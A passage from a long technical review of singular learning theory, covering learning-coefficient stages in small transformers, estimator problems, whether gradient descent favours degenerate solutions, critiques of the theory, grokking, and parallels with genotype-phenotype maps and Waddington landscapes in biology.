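| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Step 7,000 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads | None |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads | Step 17,700 |
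| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found | None |

The heads that develop in LM3 and LM4 let the model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens D, urs and ley, a previous-token head records at "urs" that "D" came just before. When "D" appears again, an induction head finds that record and raises the probability of "urs". The model can improve its predictions using earlier text without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning.

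Both probes show the boundaries between LM2 and LM3 and between LM4 and LM5. The other two boundaries appear only in the LLC. One of these comes after the model has learned which token tends to follow another, so a large change in behaviour doesn't necessarily leave a form in the output path.

The first three principal components of the language model's outputs explained 56, 15 and 7 percent of the variance. A random walk in many dimensions, with no stages, would give about 61, 15 and 7 percent, and would also trace smooth, regular curves when plotted on its principal components. The percentages therefore provide no evidence of organised development. Any evidence has to come from the forms, which must appear in several views at once.

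The regression transformers received series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. In the run that Hoogland and colleagues describe in detail, the LLC gave boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. Forms appeared at about steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The researchers match the first three forms to the first three boundaries, although the first form took two and a half times as many steps to appear as its boundary. The fourth form appeared between the third and fourth boundaries and may mark a further subdivision of that stage. No form corresponds to the last boundary.

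The LLC rose by 149 during the second regression stage, when the network learned to use the examples in its input. It then fell by 12.3 and 44.1 over the next two stages, while the loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05. During these two stages, many weights in the final normalisation step went to zero, so the output stopped depending on many other weights. This resembles the small model at a = 0, where b has no effect. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the zeroed weights explain part of the fall in the LLC. But the function was also changing, as predictions improved on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones.

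### What the journal version kept

Hoogland and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2025. It keeps the LLC stages and the evidence about what the networks learned in each, but removes the analysis of the output path. The forms and the comparison between the two probes therefore depend on the earlier preprint.

The revision gives stronger evidence that the LLC stages are repeatable. All five language-model runs went through the first four stages, and in three of them the fifth stage split into further stages. All five regression runs showed the same five stages. The regression model's final LLC rise of 3.56 is still doubtful, because repeated estimates with different random seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2.

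Curvature measures based on the Hessian did not show three of the four boundaries in the regression model. During part of the second stage, curvature fell while the estimated LLC was still rising. However, the exact position of an LLC boundary depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve, how often they save checkpoints and how flat they require a plateau to be.

The journal version describes its findings as "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development. The changes in LLC coincide with changes in behaviour and internal structure, but the study doesn't show which causes which.

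### Checkpoints that are still on a slope

The LLC is defined at a minimum, but most checkpoints aren't minima. A sampling chain that starts on a slope tends to drift toward lower loss, so the average sampled loss can be lower than the loss at w*. With the settings for the two-layer language model, the estimate for the small model at a = 1, b = (1, 1) would be about −7, although a true LLC can't be negative.

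In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates the effect for an exactly linear loss. If the slope has length g, the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ. Doubling the slope makes the estimate four times as negative, and increasing the tether strength γ brings it closer to zero.

Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough tether, but they call explaining this theoretically an open problem. They speculate that the estimator might be measuring a potential other than the loss, with a critical point at the current weights, and they compare this idea with Waddington's. Their working hypothesis in the earlier version was that parts of the network reach critical points for parts of the data. Nobody can yet calculate a landscape from either suggestion.

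Another approach doesn't require the loss at w*. The gamma distribution described above has variance λ/t², so multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by t² also gives λ. Imai proved in 2019 that this estimator approaches the true coefficient under suitable conditions. But if each loss comes from a random batch of data, the variance also includes differences between batches.

Cai evaluates the loss on several independent batches at each sampled setting of the weights. The spread among these measurements shows how much variance comes from the choice of batch, and Cai subtracts that variance. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the choice of batch accounted for 77.5 percent of the raw variance after 40 passes through the data. The corrected measure fell and then rose in all five training runs, whereas the raw variance fell between the 40th and 100th passes in every run. Across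 four tether strengths per run, the corrected measure fell and then rose in 19 of 20 cases.

The correction removes noise from the loss measurements, but not bias from the sampler or the effect of the slope. On an exactly linear loss, the variance method gives +(nβ)²g²/γ, so part of the later rise could reflect changing slopes rather than changing degeneracy. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at a chosen scale and uses the term "learning coefficient" only for cases that meet stricter conditions.

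### A solution that appears and then disappears

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also used the output analysis in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, a study of why a network may learn a general method and later stop using it. They trained transformers with about 2.65 million weights on a similar regression task. Each training sequence used one of M fixed linear rules. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a network on an unlimited supply of new rules.

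A network can solve this task in two ways. It can memorise the M rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates a rule directly from the examples and favours small coefficients. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the M training rules, while ridge regression also works on new ones.

Carroll and colleagues recorded 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences, so every checkpoint became a point with 8,192 coordinates. They computed principal components for all the runs together, which put the paths on shared axes. The second component largely separated memorising from ridge regression, although they calculated the components without including either ideal method. The first two components explained only 27.5 percent of the variance, so they miss most of the differences between checkpoints.

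With few rules, the networks moved directly towards memorising. With 362 or more, they moved towards ridge regression and stayed there. With about 16 to 128 rules, their path bent towards ridge regression before turning towards memorising, and performance on new rules improved and then got worse.

The free-energy formula could explain this detour, because it can favour a solution with a higher loss but a lower LLC until there is enough data. This requires memorising to become more complex as M increases, while its advantage in loss shrinks. Carroll and colleagues found both trends. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose above that of the ridge networks at around the value of M where the detours began.

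The test is indirect, because they measured the LLC at the end of training. Their value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many rules, not from the intermediate networks as these passed near it. The LLC of the memorising networks also unexpectedly stopped rising once M exceeded 32, possibly because the networks only partly memorised the rules.

The formula fits less well when M is large. It predicts that any finite list of rules will eventually favour memorising, yet networks trained on 362 or more rules never switched from ridge regression to memorising. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as possible explanations, but don't settle on one.

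### How individual examples affect the geometry

The LLC reduces the geometry around a network to a single number. Susceptibilities give more detail by measuring how that geometry responds to small changes in the training data. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calculates a susceptibility for each pair of a network component, such as an attention head, and a token in its context.

They hold the other weights fixed and let the component's weights vary around their trained values. The component's average excess loss measures how much its weights can move under the posterior without raising the loss much. Its susceptibility to a token is the rate at which this average changes when the token becomes slightly more common in the data. This rate equals minus the covariance, across the sampled weights, between the component's excess loss and the token's loss relative to the average, so they can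 estimate it without retraining the network.

In the small model at a = 1, b = (2, 0), let the component be the single weight b₂. More examples of the input (0, 2) would constrain b₂ more tightly, so its susceptibility to them is negative. The output for (1, 0) doesn't depend on b₂, so more of those examples would loosen the constraint, and the susceptibility is positive.

A table of these numbers, with a row for each component and a column for each token, can reveal which parts of a network respond to which patterns in the data. Wang and Murfet describe a 2025 study in which Baker and co-authors built such a table for a language model with 3 million weights. The table's second principal component linked repeated patterns in the text to the heads that make up the induction circuit.

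Patterning uses the same table in reverse. Wang and Murfet choose a desired change in the network's components, then calculate the smallest change in the training data that should produce it. Giving more weight to the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit made that circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. This is stronger evidence than two curves changing at the same time, because changing the data had the predicted effect on the circuit.

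A second experiment uses networks that give the same answers on all their training data. The task is to classify strings of brackets, and two rules classify every training string correctly. One checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal counts but incorrect nesting. The two rules are the same point in the prediction space of the training data, yet networks that use them can have different LLCs.

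Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affects the LLC of each solution. When they retrained the networks with more weight on examples that should raise the LLC of the unwanted rule, the share of networks that learned each rule changed. Their calculation assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which they describe as a hypothesis. Re-weighting the examples also changes the slopes that gradient descent follows, so it could make one rule easier to reach as well as changing the volume of weights around it.

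## Whether gradient descent prefers degenerate solutions

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, but in practice people train networks by gradient descent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

The two can disagree even in the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). If the target is the zero function, the zero-loss weights are the plane a = 0, where the local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/2, and the line b = (0, 0), where it is 1. Gradient flow keeps δ = a² − |b|² constant. If δ is positive, a can never reach zero, so the run ends on the line. If δ is negative, it ends on the plane.

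Suppose a starts uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and b uniformly at random in the unit disc. A third of the runs then end on the line, and a sixth of all runs end there with |a| above 1/2. But if we draw weights from the same distribution and keep only networks within 0.01 of the zero function, about one in 200 of those kept has |a| above 1/2. Gradient flow therefore reaches the less degenerate solutions far more often than sampling does, although the networks all compute nearly the same function.

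### Noise that resembles sampling

Ordinary training also has noise from its random batches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition under which this noise would make training a form of Bayesian sampling. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would follow the Langevin equation, which describes the noisy descent that LLC estimators approximate. At the right noise level, the chance of finding a run in a particular valley would be proportional to that valley's total posterior probability, which would favor degenerate valleys.

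The small model doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the target is zero, but each training label has random noise of variance one. On the line b = (0, 0), the output doesn't respond to a, so the noise shakes b and leaves a alone. It still has a lasting effect. With step size η, a step on one example x with error r changes δ by

η²r²[(b·x)² − a²|x|²].

Near the line, b is small and the second term dominates, so a² shrinks. With η = 0.01, a² halves about every 3,500 steps, and the weights drift towards the origin, where the LLC is 1/2.

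This noise does push training towards greater degeneracy. But on the plane a = 0 it also shrinks b, even though the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on that plane. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would leave b spread out. Without label noise, the errors vanish once the network fits the data exactly, and the drift stops.

Levine also cites Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. This makes gradient descent look closer to Bayesian learning, but the derivation alone doesn't show that repeated training runs would end in each valley in proportion to its posterior probability.

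### Counting the functions that training finds

A more direct test is to train many networks and count how often they learn each function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an early version, with training sets of 118 examples. For each training set, the researchers ran training many times from random starting weights and compared each function's frequency with an estimate of its Bayesian probability.

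If a function fits the training data exactly, its Bayesian posterior probability is the fraction of random networks that compute it, divided by the fraction that fit the data. For example, if 1 percent of random networks fit the data and 0.2 percent compute a particular function that fits, that function's posterior probability is 20 percent. Most functions would almost never appear in a random sample of networks, so the researchers estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes the random functions that very wide networks compute.

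Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found that the probability of SGD reaching a given function correlates closely with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. The posterior strongly favoured simple functions with low error. They concluded that the parameter-to-function map, rather than a special property of SGD, is the main reason large networks do well on new data. They also found smaller differences between the two probabilities that depend on training settings.

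These experiments are the best evidence that the Bayesian preference carries over to gradient descent, but they concern functions rather than weights. A function's probability adds up the volume of all the weights that compute it, so a match between training and the Bayesian probabilities doesn't show that training ends at the most degenerate of those weights. In the small model with target zero, training and sampling both produce the zero function, but they differ in a and b. The Gaussian process gives probabilities for functions, not for individual weights. A function can also have a large volume for reasons other than a low LLC, such as a large constant in front of ε^λ.

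### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse (2023), a co-author of the 2020 study, makes a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He accepts that gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling, but denies that singular learning theory explains why networks do well on new data after seeing relatively few examples.

A network can usually fit its training data with many functions, most of which would predict badly on new data. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to show why the network favours the functions that predict well. According to Skalse, this depends on the prior and the parameter-to-function map, but Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of both, including those that make a model favour needlessly complicated functions.

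His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only training example has input 1 and output 1, so f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit. Skalse argues that the weights for x⁴ have more free directions and a lower learning coefficient, and that the model would therefore be biased toward the more complicated function.

The example doesn't work as he describes. If there is enough varied data to distinguish the polynomials, each of the five coefficients adds exactly 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, whether or not it is zero, so both functions have λ = 5/2. The multiplicity m is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. If the data contain only the one data point, the LLC is 1/2 at every solution, because changing θ₁ always changes the output.

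Skalse's general point holds without the example. In the one-weight model by Lau and colleagues, a random lookup table has a much lower coefficient than the identity function. In the comments on the post, Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, agrees that such models exist. He thinks the theory, if its assumptions hold in practice, comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can predict well at all, but he thinks it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do. Skalse replied that he couldn't have described his own criticism better.

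*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the parameter-to-function map. The learning coefficient λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and that map, and it determines the Bayesian learner's expected error. This is correct, but somebody still has to show that the maps of real networks give low λ to the functions people want them to learn.

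Another commenter suggests starting from the degeneracy of spare units, which makes Bayesian learning favour functions that a smaller network can compute. To explain why networks predict well in practice, one would also have to assume that real data resemble the output of small networks.

Skalse prefers the explanation that simple functions take up exponentially more of weight space than complex ones, and that SGD roughly samples from the weights that fit the data. His explanation therefore relies on the same link between training and sampling as singular learning theory does. One commenter thinks many people underestimate the difference between training and sampling, since networks that could learn a general rule for modular addition still sometimes memorise the examples.

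### How much data the limit needs

Skalse also objects that the theory describes the limit of infinite data, where ordinary statistical theory already explains good predictions. He particularly doubts that the posterior concentrates where valleys cross.

The excess loss K = a²b², whose two valleys cross at the origin, shows how slowly this can happen. Among weights with a and b between −1 and 1 and K below 0.0001, roughly what 10,000 examples would leave, only 18 percent have both a and b within 0.1 of zero. With K below 10⁻¹², the share rises only to 69 percent. Skalse adds that if the loss isn't analytic, the crossing may never dominate.

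The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data, the theory's errors could grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and that the theory requires exact singularities. For example, the excess loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has λ = 1/2 because the squared term dominates very close to zero. But for any loss tolerance well above 10⁻⁸, the w⁴ term dominates, and the volume of weights within that tolerance shrinks as if λ were 1/4. A learner with a million examples would therefore behave as though the minimum were singular, even though its exact λ is that of a regular minimum.

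### Singular points that gradient flow avoids

A 2026 result doesn't settle the matter against degenerate solutions, though it might seem to. In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) study the sets that gradient flow can't leave. For every hidden ReLU unit, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant. Together, these constants confine a run to a surface in weight space, called the invariant set.

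An invariant set has a singular point wherever a group of hidden units has no connections to the rest of the network. At such a point, the group's constants must add up to zero, which has probability zero if the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. Even if they do, gradient flow can't reach the singular point in finite time, and a run that starts there can never reconnect the units.

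These are singularities of the invariant set, not of the loss. In the small model, the invariant set is the surface a² − |b|² = δ, which is smooth unless δ = 0, when it is a double cone with its tip at the origin. But if the target is the zero function and δ = −1, training converges to a = 0 with |b| = 1, where the invariant set is smooth but the solution lies on the more degenerate part of the fibre. A unit also adds degeneracy if its outgoing weights are zero and its incoming weights aren't, or if it duplicates another unit, and the invariant set can be smooth in both cases.

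The finite-time result is also weaker than it sounds, because gradient flow on a smooth loss doesn't reach any minimum in finite time. If |a| = |b| = 1 at the start and the target is zero, a² equals 1/(1 + 2t), so |a| is still about 0.1 after 50 units of time, and the flow keeps getting closer to the tip.

Nurisso and colleagues rule out the idea that gradient flow simplifies a network by moving from one of these singular points to the next, shutting down units completely along the way. Penalties on the weights can change this. A penalty designed to favour the singular points disconnected about 18 of the 20 hidden units in a network trained on breast-cancer data. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights worked similarly well, while weight decay and unpenalised training left all the units active.

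Their other main result shows a clearer difference from Bayesian learning. An invariant set can consist of separate pieces, and a run can't cross between them. In one small network, the last weight started out positive but had to become negative to fit the target. Training succeeded when another weight started at √3, but when that weight started at 1, training failed because the conserved quantities prevented the last weight from passing through zero. A Bayesian posterior would include the solution in both cases.

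### Transitions in a toy model

In 2023, Chen and co-authors compared training to Bayesian learning in a network small enough to list most of its important solutions. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Each input has its own direction in the plane, and the important solutions form regular polygons, such as a square, a pentagon or a hexagon. Chen and co-authors catalogued 18 low-loss critical points of this kind.

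On the Bayesian side, they calculated the loss and learning coefficient of the main polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a coefficient of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.0482, but a higher coefficient, 8.5. The free-energy formula, with a constant for each polygon, predicts that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples. When they sampled the posterior with between 100 and 1,200 examples, it switched at about 600. The constants matter at this sample size, since the formula would predict a switch at about 445 without them.

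SGD runs on the same network stayed near one polygon for a while, then moved quickly to another with a lower loss and a higher estimated LLC. Chen and co-authors suggested that every such transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, in which more data makes the posterior switch between the same two solutions.

Their experiments didn't contradict this, but the test is fairly weak. Gradient descent is designed to lower the loss, and in this model the solutions with lower loss mostly have higher coefficients, so one would expect the LLC to rise even if degeneracy had no influence on training. A run can also pass through several polygons while the dataset, and hence the posterior, stays the same.

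### Grokking as a move between valleys

Comparing solutions with nearly equal loss would help test for a preference for degeneracy. Grokking allows this comparison, because a network can reach almost zero training loss either by memorising its training examples or by learning the general rule. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, suggest that the network moves from a memorising valley with a high LLC to a generalising valley with a lower one. They use singular learning theory to rank the valleys, and treat the timing of the move as a matter of training dynamics.

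Their networks add two numbers modulo a prime p, using one layer of K hidden units that square their inputs. Each unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones, and rescaling removes one direction. For a typical solution that needs every unit, and a network that isn't too wide, this gives

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The calculation for memorisation treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the directions in which changing the outgoing weights changes the outputs. The coefficient then lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

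These formulas don't produce the ranking that the explanation requires. In the main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024, so memorisation has a coefficient of at most 27,136, while the formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the memorisation formula leaves out the incoming weights. The figure of 80,896 is also too high for this task. There are 2,809 possible input pairs with 53 outputs each, so at most 148,877 independent changes to the outputs are possible. The coefficient can be at most half that, about 74,400.

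Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a reference value and say that a trained network's LLC can be lower, for instance if the network effectively uses fewer units. For its LLC to fall below the upper limit for memorisation, the generalising network would have to use no more than 343 of its 1,024 units. But in their experiments, the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to the network's width, which they take as a sign that the wider networks aren't just small solutions with redundant units added.

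The measurements support their explanation better than the formulas do. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC estimate, which used only training data, rose to a peak and then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on new examples rose sharply. The average curvature of the loss followed a similar course until the network had learned the rule, then started to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling.

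These networks moved towards weights with higher estimated degeneracy after training accuracy had reached its maximum. The reason is less clear, because training included weight decay, which favours small weights regardless of degeneracy, and changes in the scale of the weights can also affect the estimate. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Mandt and co-authors that noisy SGD with a constant step size often approximates Bayesian sampling, but they say a complete theoretical connection is still missing.

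### Opposing staircases

Levine proposes looking for that connection in deep linear networks, where mathematicians can solve the training dynamics exactly. Take the network with two inputs, two linear hidden units and two outputs, and let the target again be diag(2, 1). If the initial weights are small, balanced between the layers and aligned with the target, the strength a of each coordinate grows separately according to

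da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is its target strength, 2 or 1. If both strengths start at one millionth, the first gets halfway to its target after 3.6 units of time and the second after 6.9. In between, the network computes almost exactly diag(2, 0), and the loss stays near 1/2. The loss therefore comes down like a staircase, with a flat step near each saddle.

Levine asks whether a measure of complexity rises in steps as the loss falls in steps. The LLC can't serve as that measure, because it isn't defined at a saddle. Let u and v be the second hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights for the missing coordinate. Near the saddle at diag(2, 0), if the other weights stay fixed, the loss is ½(1 − uv)², or about ½ − uv. This is below the saddle's loss of ½ wherever u and v have the same sign, which is half of the neighbourhood. The set of weights with a loss below ½ + ε includes that half however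 small ε is, so its volume doesn't shrink to zero and has no useful exponent.

Levine mentions one candidate, a two-sided exponent based only on the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For the missing coordinate alone, these are the weights with |uv| below about ε, and the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where uv = 1, it is 1/2, so the exponent falls as the loss falls. In the full network, it is 1 at the saddles for the zero function and diag(2, 0), and 2 at the minimum. Adding more coordinates wouldn't produce more steps between the saddles, because the exponent can't exceed 1 wherever the loss goes both above and below the saddle's value. A staircase with a separate step for each saddle would therefore need a different measure.

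Finding such a measure and proving that it increases would show that, for one family of networks, gradient flow passes through its saddles in order of a quantity that controls Bayesian generalisation. It would not show that gradient descent prefers more degenerate solutions among those with equal loss. In the network with target diag(2, 1), all the zero-loss weights compute the same function and have an LLC of 2, so none is more degenerate than the others.

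## Many-to-one maps in biology, and a Waddington landscape drawn for a network

The genotype-phenotype map is biology's counterpart to the parameter-to-function map. It sends each genetic sequence to the trait it produces, and many sequences usually produce the same trait. The set of all genotypes with the same phenotype is analogous to a fibre in weight space.

### One fold, many sequences

The best-studied example is RNA, a chain of four kinds of letter (A, C, G and U) that folds because some letters pair with others. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) computed the fold, if any, of each of the 16,777,216 possible 12-letter chains. Of these, 85 percent don't fold, and the rest share 57 folds. The most common fold has 218,567 chains and the rarest has 54. The number of folds depends on the folding model, and *The promiscuity and degeneracy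 of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports 47 for the same chains.

A fold's neutral network links sequences that share the fold and differ by one letter. A folded sequence has 36 possible single-letter mutations, and on average about 17 of them preserve the fold. The average is higher in larger networks, so common folds also withstand mutation better.

All but two of the folds have neutral networks in several separate pieces. One fold has 800 sequences, in pieces of 404, 341 and 55. The pairing rules explain much of this. A pair can change from G–C to G–U to A–U one letter at a time, but changing G–C to C–G that way means passing through G–G or C–C, which don't pair. The two branches of the small model's hyperbola are similarly separate because *a* can't change sign without passing through zero.

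A population spreads unevenly over a neutral network. Suppose three sequences lie in a row, each one mutation from the next, and selection removes every mutant that leaves the row. In Aguirre and colleagues' equations, 41 percent of the population then ends up on the middle sequence and 29 percent on each end, because mutants of the middle one survive more often. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would give each sequence a probability of one third. Gradient descent without noise would stay at whichever solution it reached first.

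### Why simple traits have more genotypes

The number of sequences per fold also varies greatly in longer RNA. For chains of 20 letters, 95 percent of sequences belong to 10 percent of the folds, according to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that the common phenotypes tend to be the simple ones. A symmetrical shape repeats its parts, so it takes fewer instructions to build, and the rest of the genome is free to vary. The small model's zero function has a large fibre for much the same reason. Their theory limits the probability that a random genotype produces a phenotype of complexity K to at most

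2^(−aK − b),

where a and b depend on the map. With a = 0.75, ten more units of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 180. It is only an upper limit, so a simple phenotype can still be rare.

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea by simulating the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. They gave all shapes of 16 tiles the same fitness, which was the highest possible. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and the 17 most symmetrical ones made up about 30 percent of the outcomes. Selection can't explain that bias, because the shapes were equally fit. They found a similar bias in natural RNA and in a model of the yeast cell cycle, and they cite the experiments in which training found functions about as often as random sampling did.

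*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) describes simulations by Schaper and Louis in which populations found common phenotypes orders of magnitude faster than rare ones. A common phenotype could take over even when a fitter, rarer one was reachable.

The number of genotypes that produce a phenotype corresponds to the volume of weights in singular learning theory. But sequences are discrete, so there is no tolerance to shrink and no learning coefficient. This bias is also harder to show in the development of whole organisms. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer drawings that imitate development, but notes that far less data exists for real development than for RNA.

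### Constants that hardly matter

Redundancy in biology can be approximate. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) studied 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms and metabolism, each with from about ten to more than 200 parameters. They measured how much the predicted amounts of each molecule changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. In every model, a few combinations of parameters had a large effect on the predictions and many had almost none. In all but one model, the eigenvalues of the sensitivity matrix spanned a factor of more than a million, so the parameters could move over 1,000 times as far in the loosest direction as in the stiffest for the same change in behaviour.

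Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy. Some of the same researchers had earlier fitted a 48-parameter model of cell signalling to 68 data points. Every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model made predictions precise enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of them.

These parameters shape Waddington's surface, like K and r in the one-gene model. That model contains an exact redundancy too. If only a few of the proteins have formed pairs, F₂ is about F²/D, where D measures how easily a pair comes apart. The self-stimulation term then becomes

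s₁F²/(KD + F²).

Doubling K and halving D leaves the surface unchanged, just as rescaling a and b leaves the network's function unchanged. Comparing surfaces is therefore a better way to predict what a cell will do than comparing lists of constants.

Which constants matter also depends on the experiment. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, warn that a new experiment can make an omitted detail important, so that the model no longer fits. Prediction space likewise depends on the choice of inputs.

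Another option is to draw the landscape over a few hidden traits. *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems* (2024) describes a study by Kinsler and co-authors of about 292 yeast mutants in about 45 environments. Each mutant and each environment gets a list of about eight numbers, and the inner product of a mutant's list and an environment's list gives the mutant's fitness in that environment. This is far more compact than the genome, but the axes aren't unique. Any invertible 8×8 matrix can transform the mutants' lists without changing the fitness values if its inverse transforms the environments' lists to compensate, as with the queries and keys in an attention head.

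### Equal phenotypes, unequal prospects

Two genotypes with the same phenotype can differ in what they are likely to evolve into. Ikeda, Kaneko and Hatakeyama (2026), in *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map*, examine this in a model small enough to check all 32,768 genotypes. A phenotype is a pattern of six genes, each on or off. A genotype sets whether each of the 15 pairs of genes tends toward the same state or opposite states. Patterns that match more of these tendencies are more probable, but noise weakens this effect. The environment favors a particular pattern in the first three genes, and the model treats a pattern and its exact opposite as equivalent.

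Suppose selection favors genotypes whose first three genes are in the same state. In genotype A, every pair of genes is pushed toward the same state. Genotype B differs only in that genes 1 and 3 are pushed toward opposite states. With very little noise, both genotypes almost always put all six genes in the same state. At the study's higher noise level, A does so 60 percent of the time and B 45 percent. But if selection starts to favor genotypes in which gene 3 is in the opposite state to genes 1 and 2, A needs three mutations to reliably produce the new pattern, and B needs only two.

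Ikeda and colleagues found this trade-off across all the genotypes. The most reliable genotypes tended to lie deep inside the region of high fitness, where most mutations do little harm. The less reliable ones lay near its edge, closer to the regions where fitness is high in other environments. In simulated evolution, strong noise in a constant environment favoured genotypes in the interior, and frequent changes of environment favoured those near the edge.

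Networks that compute the same function can likewise learn differently. But gradient descent follows a slope determined by the weights, whereas mutations are random, so what a genotype can evolve into depends on its neighbours' phenotypes. Levine draws a different comparison with evolvability, which is that networks with the same behaviour can differ in how easily people can understand them.

Whole populations can reverse the trade-off. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* explains a result by Wagner on RNA. A single robust genotype has fewer new phenotypes next to it, but a robust phenotype has a larger neutral network, which borders on more phenotypes in total. A population that spreads across the network can reach them. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008),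 virus populations founded by robust clones evolved more resistance to heat than those founded by fragile ones. A single training run has no such population, because it occupies only one point on its fibre at a time, however large the fibre is.

Laboratory evolution also shows that the starting genotype matters. Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, evolved four related enzymes towards the same new function and got different outcomes. One began with low fitness at the new task but ended up significantly fitter than the others. However, the enzymes already differed at that task before the experiment, so they are more like networks that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere than like networks that compute exactly the same function.

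### Canalisation is a different property

Canalisation, Waddington's term for development that reaches its usual outcome despite disturbance, requires a mechanism that corrects the disturbance. A neutral network has no such mechanism, so nothing pushes a sequence back after it mutates into another with the same fold.

The small model shows both properties. Suppose it has reached the target (2, 0) with a = 1 and b = (2, 0), and a disturbance raises a to 1.2, which changes the function to (2.4, 0). Gradient flow brings the function back to (2, 0), so the function is canalised against this disturbance. The position along the fibre isn't, because the weights settle at a = 1.05 and b = (1.91, 0) instead of returning to their original values.

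In living things, canalisation can produce redundancy. If development compensates for a mutation's effects, the mutation can persist unnoticed. *Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks* attributes the build-up of hidden mutations in its simulations to robust development. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a real example in fruit flies, where stress on the protein Hsp90 exposes hidden genetic differences and the flies develop a variety of forms.

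A cell's genome stays nearly fixed while its state moves across Waddington's landscape, whereas neutral networks describe changes to the genome over generations. The model by Ikeda and colleagues uses a separate landscape for each process, one over patterns of gene activity for a fixed genotype and one over genotypes. Training has no such separation, since only the weights move. Movement along a fibre is closer to neutral evolution than to development, so the best place to look for canalisation is in the function the neural network computes.

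### A landscape for memories

*A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (Boukacem, Leary and colleagues, 2023) draws a landscape in a third way, over the separate parts of a network. Its model is based on the Hopfield network, in which neurons change their activity until it matches one of several stored patterns. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes these patterns as attractors and reviews their use as models of cell types. In that picture, the ball is the network's activity and the patterns stay fixed. Boukacem and colleagues instead followed the patterns as the network learned them.

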